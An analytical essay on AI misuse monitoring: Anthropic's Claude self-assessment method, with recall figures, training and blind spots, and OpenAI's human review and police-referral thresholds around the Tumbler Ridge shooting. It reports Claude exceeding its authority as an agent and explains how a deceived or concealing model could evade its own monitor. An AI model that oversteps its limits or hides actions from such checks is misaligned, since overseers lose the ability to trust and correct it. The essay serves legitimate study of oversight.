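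AI寒武纪 reports that an assessment averages about ten tokens and that the method adds less than 2% to the computation on production traffic. Some separate classifiers add nearly a quarter. Ten tokens are too few for a complete record that includes a reason, so Claude presumably writes much shorter records for the harmless conversations that make up most of the traffic.

An activation probe takes even less compute and also reuses the guarded model's internal states. But a probe combines those states with a small set of learned weights, whereas self-assessment applies the whole model to them. This greatly affects which concepts the monitor can use, because Claude can draw on anything it understood in order to reply, such as the meaning of a code word, when it makes its assessment. This doesn't help when a user spreads a harmful project over several conversations, because Claude's assessment then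 lacks the same information as its reply.

### How recall depends on the size of the model

Anthropic compared four sizes of model at a false-positive rate of 1%. 新智元 reports that the smallest caught about 16% of the conversations it should have flagged, the two middle sizes 44% and 53%, and the largest 96%. The smallest model's low recall fits Checkervarty's finding that a small model may lack the features for a concept, although that study used a different concept and method.

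Four models are too few to show how recall depends on size, and the jump from 53% to 96% may be partly due to other differences between the last two. But the trend supports Zhang and colleagues' claim that the assessment improves as the models do. It also limits who can use the method, because a company that runs a small model to save money would still need a larger judge for at least a sample of its traffic.

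For Claude Fable 5, Zhang and colleagues report 78% recall at the same false-positive rate, and 94% for high-priority conversations. According to 新智元, these figures come from a sample of production traffic, and high priority means a score of 7 or more. The comparison of model sizes probably used different conversations, so the 78% doesn't show that Fable 5 performs between the second-largest model and the largest.

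### Training Claude to assess itself

Anthropic trained Claude for this task in two stages. In the first, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, received the full safety policies and wrote example assessments, which Claude learned to imitate. According to 新智元, the training data included more than a thousand pairs of requests. Each pair matched a harmful request, such as scanning the servers on a hospital's internal network, with a harmless one that is easily misjudged, such as explaining a type of security flaw to a student before an exam. Some conversations were in other languages or in disguised text.

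Many of these conversations show Claude complying with a harmful request, because the assessment has to work when the refusal has failed. Ordinary training on them would also teach Claude to comply. The researchers avoided this by counting only errors in the assessment:

loss = −Σ log p(xₜ | everything before xₜ), summed over the tokens t of the assessment

Here p is the probability that Claude gives to the teacher's token xₜ. In the ransomware example, the training makes only the correct assessment more likely. Claude reads the script as context and is not rewarded for writing it.

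The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which Claude wrote its own assessments and received scores for them. AI寒武纪 lists six criteria. They cover whether the record had a valid format, flagged the right conversations, named the right category and subcategory, and correctly stated whether Claude had refused, as well as how close its priority was to the teacher's.

The training also helps explain why self-assessment takes little compute. The teacher needed the policies in its prompt, but Claude learned to apply them without that, so the instruction after each reply can be very short. However, changing a policy may require more training, whereas a developer can update a prompted judge by editing its instructions.

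### Harms left out of the training

Anthropic tested whether Claude had learned more than a list of forbidden subjects. According to AI寒武纪, the researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or of financial fraud from the training data, trained the model on the rest, and then tested it on the category it had not seen. Recall hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed at 80% to 90% or higher.

This is the most direct evidence so far about harms that a monitor was never trained to flag. The probes in Checkervarty's study did little better than chance on kinds of failure missing from their training data. That study measured something else, so the numbers are not comparable, but there is good reason to expect a difference. A probe learns what harm is from its labelled examples, whereas Claude learned what fraud is from its general training, and the assessment training mainly taught it to report what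 it recognises.

Suppose the training examples cover weapons and hacking but not fraud, and a user asks for messages from an invented investor who befriends lonely people and then asks them for money. A probe has no examples to teach it that such messages are harmful. Claude can tell that the messages deceive people to take their money, and it has learned from the other categories that it should flag requests to hurt someone.

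But the researchers removed only the labels. Claude still knew what fraud was from its reading, and had presumably learned in other training to refuse to help with it. The test shows that a capable model can do without labels for a well-known kind of harm. It is much weaker evidence about harms the model does not recognise, such as a new kind of attack that looks like ordinary work.

The categories also overlap. An email that pretends to be from a bank is both fraud and a common first step in a cyberattack, so a model trained without any fraud examples may still have learned from similar cases in the hacking category. A harder test would remove every category that involves deception, or use a kind of misuse that appeared only after the model's training.

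新智元 reports that about a third of the flags in real traffic concerned conduct that Anthropic's existing rules did not cover. According to AI寒武纪, the unusual finds included attempts to extract Claude's reasoning to train another model, attempts to plant instructions, and cases where Claude, working as an agent, did things the user had not authorised. A flag that fits no rule may point to a real problem or be a mistake, so a person has to read the conversation to find out which.

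### Recall measured against another Claude

Self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier, another Claude model with written instructions, flags. The share of all harmful conversations that self-assessment catches is unknown, because nobody knows how many both of them missed.

Suppose the stronger classifier recognises 800 of 1,000 harmful conversations. Self-assessment flags 78% of those 800, or 624. If it misses all of the other 200, its true recall is 62%. If it catches 150 of them, its recall is 77%, but the test counts those 150 correct flags as false alarms. So the measure leaves out harms that both models miss, and it counts self-assessment's correct flags as errors when only the stronger classifier misses the harm.

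The two are likely to overlook some of the same harms because both are Claude models and probably learned from much of the same material. Training makes them more alike because it rewards Claude for agreeing with a teacher that is also a Claude model. AI寒武纪 notes that if the teacher has a blind spot, the student will have it too. The removed-category test cannot reveal such a blind spot because the teacher can already recognize fraud.

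Finding shared blind spots requires labels from a source other than Claude. Experts could label a random sample of the traffic, including conversations that Claude rated as harmless. Anthropic could also start from harm discovered another way, such as through a fraud victim's complaint, and check how Claude had assessed the conversations behind it. If Claude had given most of them low priority, the 78% figure would be a poor guide to that kind of misuse.

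### From single flags to accounts

A 1% false-positive rate is high for a monitor that checks all traffic, and it is 20 times the rate at which Anthropic's biology classifiers flag traffic. 新智元 quotes a user who points out that 1% of Claude's ordinary traffic is a lot of innocent people.

Making the judge cheaper does not solve this problem. In the file-tidying example, sending everything to the judge paid off only if a missed harm cost more than about $33, and false alarms accounted for about $28 of that. A judge that cost a fiftieth as much would lower that threshold only to about $28, so the developer also has to make false alarms cheaper.

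Anthropic uses the flags after the fact. Each night, the system groups the day's flags by organisation and refers any organisation with several high-priority flags to the staff who enforce Anthropic's rules. A single mistaken flag therefore doesn't interrupt a user or take much of a reviewer's time.

Suppose an account has 20 conversations a day and reviewers look at every account with at least three flags. If all 20 conversations are harmless, the account gets 0.2 flags a day on average, and its chance of reaching a reviewer is about 0.1%. If five of them are harmful and Claude flags each of those with 78% probability, the chance is about 93%.

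This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which they are not when a concept is missing. A computer security teacher whose exercises look like attacks may get several flags every day, while a fraudster whose method Claude doesn't recognise may get none in a month. Grouping removes random errors but not these. A simple count of flags would also send every large customer to the reviewers, because a company with 100,000 harmless conversations a day would collect about 1,000 false flags. The priority scores, or the share of an organisation's conversations that are flagged, would be a better guide.

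For authorised security work, Anthropic can give Claude a fact that is not in the conversation. AI寒武纪 reports that an administrator can add a label to the assessment instruction saying that a customer is legitimately studying flaws in a particular open-source system. Claude then stops flagging work on that system but still flags attacks on others. Users cannot get this permission by claiming to have it, because the label is in the hidden instruction. The permission is also narrower than an access programme that gives a customer more freedom on every task in a field.

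### What the method found, and when

Claude's self-assessment flagged more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single API customer, and Anthropic passed evidence to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American organisation that collects such reports. In September, self-assessment flags also led Anthropic to a group using Claude Code to automate scams that begin by winning the victim's trust.

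Zhang and colleagues confirm that the method revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, and that it helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. According to 新智元, more than half of the organisations it flagged had triggered no other safeguard in the previous month. That figure is better evidence of the method's value than the 78%, because it doesn't depend on agreement with another classifier. It also suggests that the older safeguards had serious gaps, since any monitor for that kind of harm should have easily detected a customer responsible for 100,000 violations.

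Self-assessment did less well when it was used to block attackers in real time. It lowered their success rate on a set of test tasks only from 79% to 54%, because blocked attackers learn that they have been noticed and can try something else. When the model only recorded its assessments, it flagged 21 of 24 test runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 69% to 96%.

Working in the background delays the response. The user in the ransomware example already has the script when Claude reports it, and a flag from early in the day may wait almost 24 hours for the nightly grouping, then longer for a person to review it. This delay is acceptable for a scam that runs for weeks, because closing the account still prevents most of the damage. It is a poor defence where a single answer could be enough to cause the harm, as thezvi fears for biological weapons, so Anthropic still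 needs classifiers that can stop a reply.

新智元 reports that customers can avoid self-assessment only through a business agreement under which Anthropic does not retain their data. Other safeguards have to cover those customers. Some users object to the secrecy, or think they should decide for themselves what is acceptable.

### When the monitor shares the model's mistakes

The main objection is that a model misled during a conversation may still be misled when it assesses that conversation. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that small moderation models reason less well but are isolated from the prompt that persuaded the main model to cooperate. If a user has convinced Claude that an attack is an authorised exercise, that false story is still in Claude's context when it makes the assessment.

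Another concern is that a model often rates its own action as less risky in a follow-up question than when it sees the same action in a new conversation. In experiments with several language models, this effect was strongest when the model really had produced the action, so a test on conversations written by other models can miss it. When models were tested on recognising faulty code, the AUROC was 0.99 for code from another model and 0.89 for the model's own. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. Opening a new conversation largely avoids the problem, but the model then has to read everything again, which removes the cost advantage.

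Anthropic's training should reduce this leniency, since it includes conversations in which Claude complied and rewards Claude for answering honestly about whether it refused. The ransomware example shows that Claude can report its own failure. The 78% also comes from real conversations with Fable 5, so it already reflects any leniency toward ordinary misuse. But most of that misuse probably involves no elaborate attempt to deceive the model, and recall could be much lower on the few conversations in which a skilled attacker did deceive it.

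Anthropic answers that self-assessment is one layer among several. This answer is weaker the more often the layers fail together. Anthropic found many organisations that its other safeguards had missed, so the overlap in failures is far from complete for ordinary misuse. There is no comparable evidence for attacks designed to deceive Claude.

The reply is weakest when the harm comes from Claude itself. In its self-assessments, Claude has reported several cases in which it exceeded its authority as an agent. This is encouraging, but the count leaves out any cases it failed to report. A model that deliberately hid a harmful action from the user could also leave it out of the assessment. O'Shei expects companies to combine self-assessment with fixed limits that the model cannot get around by arguing. A developer could also send a sample of the conversations Claude rated harmless to a judge from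 another company, or at least to a new copy of Claude that took no part in them.

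## Human review at OpenAI before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

The most serious flags from a classifier or from Claude's self-assessment eventually go to a person. Specialist reviewers see selected cases, so they should do better than users who approve a long stream of commands without reading them. But the best-known case of specialist review led to a dispute over whether OpenAI should have called the police about a user who later killed eight people.

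### From the flag to the shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, and about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, adds that some employees thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the police, but the leaders decided against it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) confirms that OpenAI banned the account but did not refer her to the police. OpenAI's policy was to contact the police only about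 an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and it concluded that this account did not meet that threshold.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and brother at home. *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026) reports that she then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself. About 25 other people were injured. She had opened a second ChatGPT account after the ban, and OpenAI found it only after the police named her, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account*.

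The automated stage worked on the first account, flagging the conversations and passing them to people. A better classifier might have caught the second account, but it would not have changed the decision in June. It is disputed whether the staff misjudged the case or the company's leaders overruled them. British Columbia's lawsuit alleges that the review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the leadership refused. If so, the reviewers had recognised the danger, and the fault lay in the threshold or in who had the authority to apply it. If the staff were divided, they may have lacked the evidence to decide.

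The messages would help settle this, but they have never been made public. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that OpenAI refused to give them to the province. No court has tested the allegations.

### Violent imagination and violent plans

Suppose two users each spend several evenings describing an attack on a school, one for a novel and the other to rehearse a real attack. A reviewer might check whether the messages name a target, a weapon and a time, but the novelist may need all three for the plot, and the attacker may not mention any of them. If both users write the same words, a classifier, a judge and a human expert who have only the text must treat them alike, as in the worked example.

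Real conversations are rarely identical, and a careful reader may notice that one user keeps returning to a grievance against a real person. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI says it uses human review partly because automated systems can pick up a worrying signal without fully capturing intent or nuance. But people disagree about such signals. The researchers who developed the high-stakes probe often disagreed with each other about how much was at stake in a conversation, which is probably easier to judge than what someone intends to do.

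A third kind of user has violent thoughts but no plan, and may form one later. Even a reviewer who understood this person perfectly might be unable to predict what they would do in seven months. Nobody has shown whether Van Rootselaar had a plan in June 2025. If she didn't, OpenAI's finding of "no imminent risk" may have been correct but a poor guide to whether someone should have looked into her situation.

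### Evidence outside the conversation

The police had dealt with Van Rootselaar several times before the attack and had apprehended her under the Mental Health Act more than once, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*. As far as is known, nobody had both this history and the messages OpenAI held. Referring the case to the police could have been worthwhile even if OpenAI's staff could not tell imagination from planning, because the police had different information.

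A call to the police might also have changed little. Officers who had already intervened several times could have seen the messages as further signs of what they already knew. British Columbia's claim that one telephone call could have prevented the shooting is plausible, but it depends on how the police would have responded and whether the effect would have lasted until February.

Other evidence might have helped as well, at some cost in privacy:

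| Evidence | What it could reveal | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|
| The user's other conversations | whether the subject fades or becomes more practical | staff read more private messages, most of them harmless |
| Links between accounts | whether a banned user has returned | the company keeps identifying data on people it has banned |
| Police and health records | earlier crises, access to weapons | the company learns users' medical and police history, or the police learn what users wrote |
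| A question to a relative or friend | what is happening in the user's life | someone close to the user learns about the messages |

The ban made evidence harder to collect. Van Rootselaar moved to another account that OpenAI did not connect with the first, so its staff could not see whether her messages were becoming more specific. OpenAI could have avoided this by leaving the first account open and monitoring it, but it would then have knowingly continued to serve someone it considered potentially violent.

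OpenAI could also consult outside experts before deciding whether to call the police. Giansante's *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* describes a protocol under which Canadian experts would assess flagged conversations. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, reportedly discussed it with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in February 2026. Experts might interpret the text better than OpenAI's staff, but they would still lack the user's police history unless someone told them who the user was and authorized them to look up the records.

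### The threshold for calling the police

One argument for earlier referral is that a mistaken police visit is usually much less serious than a missed attack, and a chatbot company cannot visit a user's home or check for weapons. Giansante also objects to letting companies set their own standard. Banks must report transactions linked to money laundering or terrorist financing, and health professionals have duties to report patients who pose a serious threat. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because a bank has identified its customer and a doctor has usually met the patient, while a chatbot company may have little more than an email address and some text.

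According to The Standard, OpenAI argues for a high threshold because broader alerts could cause unintended harm. Armed officers at the door can be frightening or dangerous for someone who was writing fiction or is in a mental-health crisis. People who expect their messages to reach the police may also stop mentioning violent thoughts to a chatbot that could have directed them to help. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, a response to the shooting, law professor Geist (2026) favours making companies more open about their safeguards over having them report more users.

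The two positions can be compared with a simple rule. Let p be the probability that a user will carry out an attack, s the chance that a referral would prevent it, M the harm of the attack and B the harm of an unnecessary referral. A referral does more good than harm when

p · s · M > (1 − p) · B

Suppose an attack is 1,000 times as harmful as an unnecessary referral, and a referral would prevent one attack in four. The company should then call the police whenever p, the probability of an attack, is above 1/251, or about 0.4%. Few people would call a 0.4% risk "credible and imminent", so on these invented numbers OpenAI's rule was much too strict. At this threshold, though, the company accepts 1,000 needless referrals for each attack it prevents. Anyone who thinks the police should not visit 1,000 innocent people to prevent one attack has to reject either the numbers or the method of weighing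 them.

### How many similar accounts were harmless?

A fair judgement of the decision in June 2025 requires knowing how many users wrote similar descriptions of gun violence and never hurt anyone, because such descriptions look like an obvious warning once a shooting has happened. OpenAI has not published that number.

Whether referral does more good than harm depends heavily on how many flagged users are future attackers. Suppose, as an invented example, that OpenAI's systems flag 10,000 such accounts a year and ten of the users go on to attack someone. Reviewers who refer 80% of the future attackers and 5% of everyone else would refer 8 future attackers and about 500 harmless users to the police. About 1.6% of the referrals would then concern a future attacker, well above the 0.4% threshold. If only one of the 10,000 users were a future attacker, only about 0.16% of referrals from equally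 skilled reviewers would concern one, and referral would do more harm than good.

According to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a summary of a second Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year to law enforcement, and some staff wanted to refer more while the legal team argued for users' privacy. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. If both figures count the same kind of case, the annual rate has risen at least 26-fold.

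That comparison is uncertain. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that it gave no breakdown by outcome. The referrals may have prevented many attacks or none. A count of how many led police to a weapon, a plan or a person in need of help would be much more informative, though it would still leave out dangerous users whom OpenAI did not refer.

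OpenAI reports other harms far more often. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026. This is probably partly because an image of child abuse is itself evidence of a crime, whereas a description of a shooting usually isn't.

### What OpenAI changed

Solomon summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa two weeks after the shooting and was disappointed with what they offered. The justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened legislation. On 26 February, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, replied in a letter. The Logic quotes a passage in which she wrote that OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered that account under its current protocol.

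Under the revised criteria, a user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI can treat the risk as imminent and credible. This makes it easier to catch attackers who withhold those details, but it will also bring in more people who only imagine violence. BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports that mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

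The statement about the June account is weak evidence that the new criteria work, because OpenAI made it knowing what the user had gone on to do. Global News asked when the criteria had changed and got no answer. A more convincing test would give reviewers a mix of old accounts, including this one, without telling them what happened afterwards. The number of harmless users they referred would matter as much as whether they referred Van Rootselaar.

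Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that Altman apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. In October, OpenAI announced several responses short of a police referral. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Ending a chat does little to stop someone who already has a weapon, but doing it by mistake does less damage than a mistaken police visit, so OpenAI can justify it on weaker evidence. Anthropic could likewise act on weaker evidence when it sent flagged biology questions to an older model.

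ChatGPT will also give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. This avoids judging intent, but historians and journalists lose some useful answers. The first of OpenAI's planned reports on its violence safeguards is due in early 2027.

### The number of reviewers and the time they take

Trained reviewers at OpenAI first examine the conversations that its software flags. They can dismiss a case, ban the user or refer the case for a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the risk. OpenAI reports a case to the police only if this investigation finds the risk serious enough. People at either stage can therefore keep a dangerous user's case from reaching the police.

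OpenAI has described its reviewers as a "small team", but its account of the process doesn't include how many there are, how long they spend on each case or how often they agree. In the invented example, reviewing 10,000 flags a year at half an hour each would take 5,000 hours, or about three full-time reviewers. If OpenAI lowered the automated threshold and flagged ten times as many accounts, it would need about thirty reviewers, and most of the added cases would be harmless. Priority scores like those in Claude's self-assessments can put urgent cases first, but someone still has to read the remaining cases or decide to leave them unread.

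*Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a user who told Claude on a Friday afternoon in August 2026 that he had bought a rifle and that Anthropic's chief executive was his target. Anthropic notified the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday, more than three and a half days later. A spokesperson said the process had worked as intended. The man told a local news site that he had been joking, and as of early September the police had not arrested him.

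Anthropic's rules allow it to give the police information without a legal order in an emergency, when prompt action may prevent imminent physical harm. A wait of more than three days is hard to reconcile with that purpose. No public information shows whether the case spent the weekend waiting for a reviewer or whether staff needed the time to decide. More weekend staff could help if the case was waiting, but if staff were deciding, they may have needed clearer criteria.

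In the second case, a woman in Florida told Claude early on 26 September that she would "shoot up" the local sheriff's office. About 20 hours later she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages and reviewers reported them. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that she was arrested before the end of the month and charged with a felony punishable by up to 15 years in prison. According to the sheriff, she said she used Claude as a diary.

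Both users named a target and a weapon, which made these cases easier to escalate than a case where the user only describes scenarios. But both cases also had a harmless explanation that a reviewer could not have confirmed or ruled out from the text. The Florida case also shows that a referral can have serious consequences for the user even if nobody is hurt. Brinsa objects that Anthropic has not published who makes such decisions, how quickly or by what threshold, but does not argue that the company should have stayed silent.

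### The law, the lawsuits and the inquest

As of late May 2026, Canada had no clear legal framework requiring AI companies to report dangerous users, according to Giansante. AI Law Wiki's *News OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026) describes a similar gap in the United States. A legal duty would remove some of the inconsistency between companies, but lawmakers would have to choose a threshold without knowing how many harmless users would be reported. If companies first had to publish their flags, referrals and outcomes, lawmakers could use that data to choose the threshold.

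Victims' families filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in California, and school staff and students filed 30 more in September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). On 18 September, Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where most of the witnesses and records are. Three days later, the province announced its own suit in San Francisco, on the grounds that OpenAI decided there not to call the police. No ruling on OpenAI's motions has been reported.

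British Columbia's chief coroner ordered an inquest in March. A jury of five to seven people will hear witnesses in public and can recommend changes, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*. The inquest will examine the role of AI, along with the shooter's access to weapons and mental-health care in rural areas. No hearing date is public yet. The inquest may show better than the lawsuits what a referral could have changed, because it covers both OpenAI's decision and what the authorities already knew.
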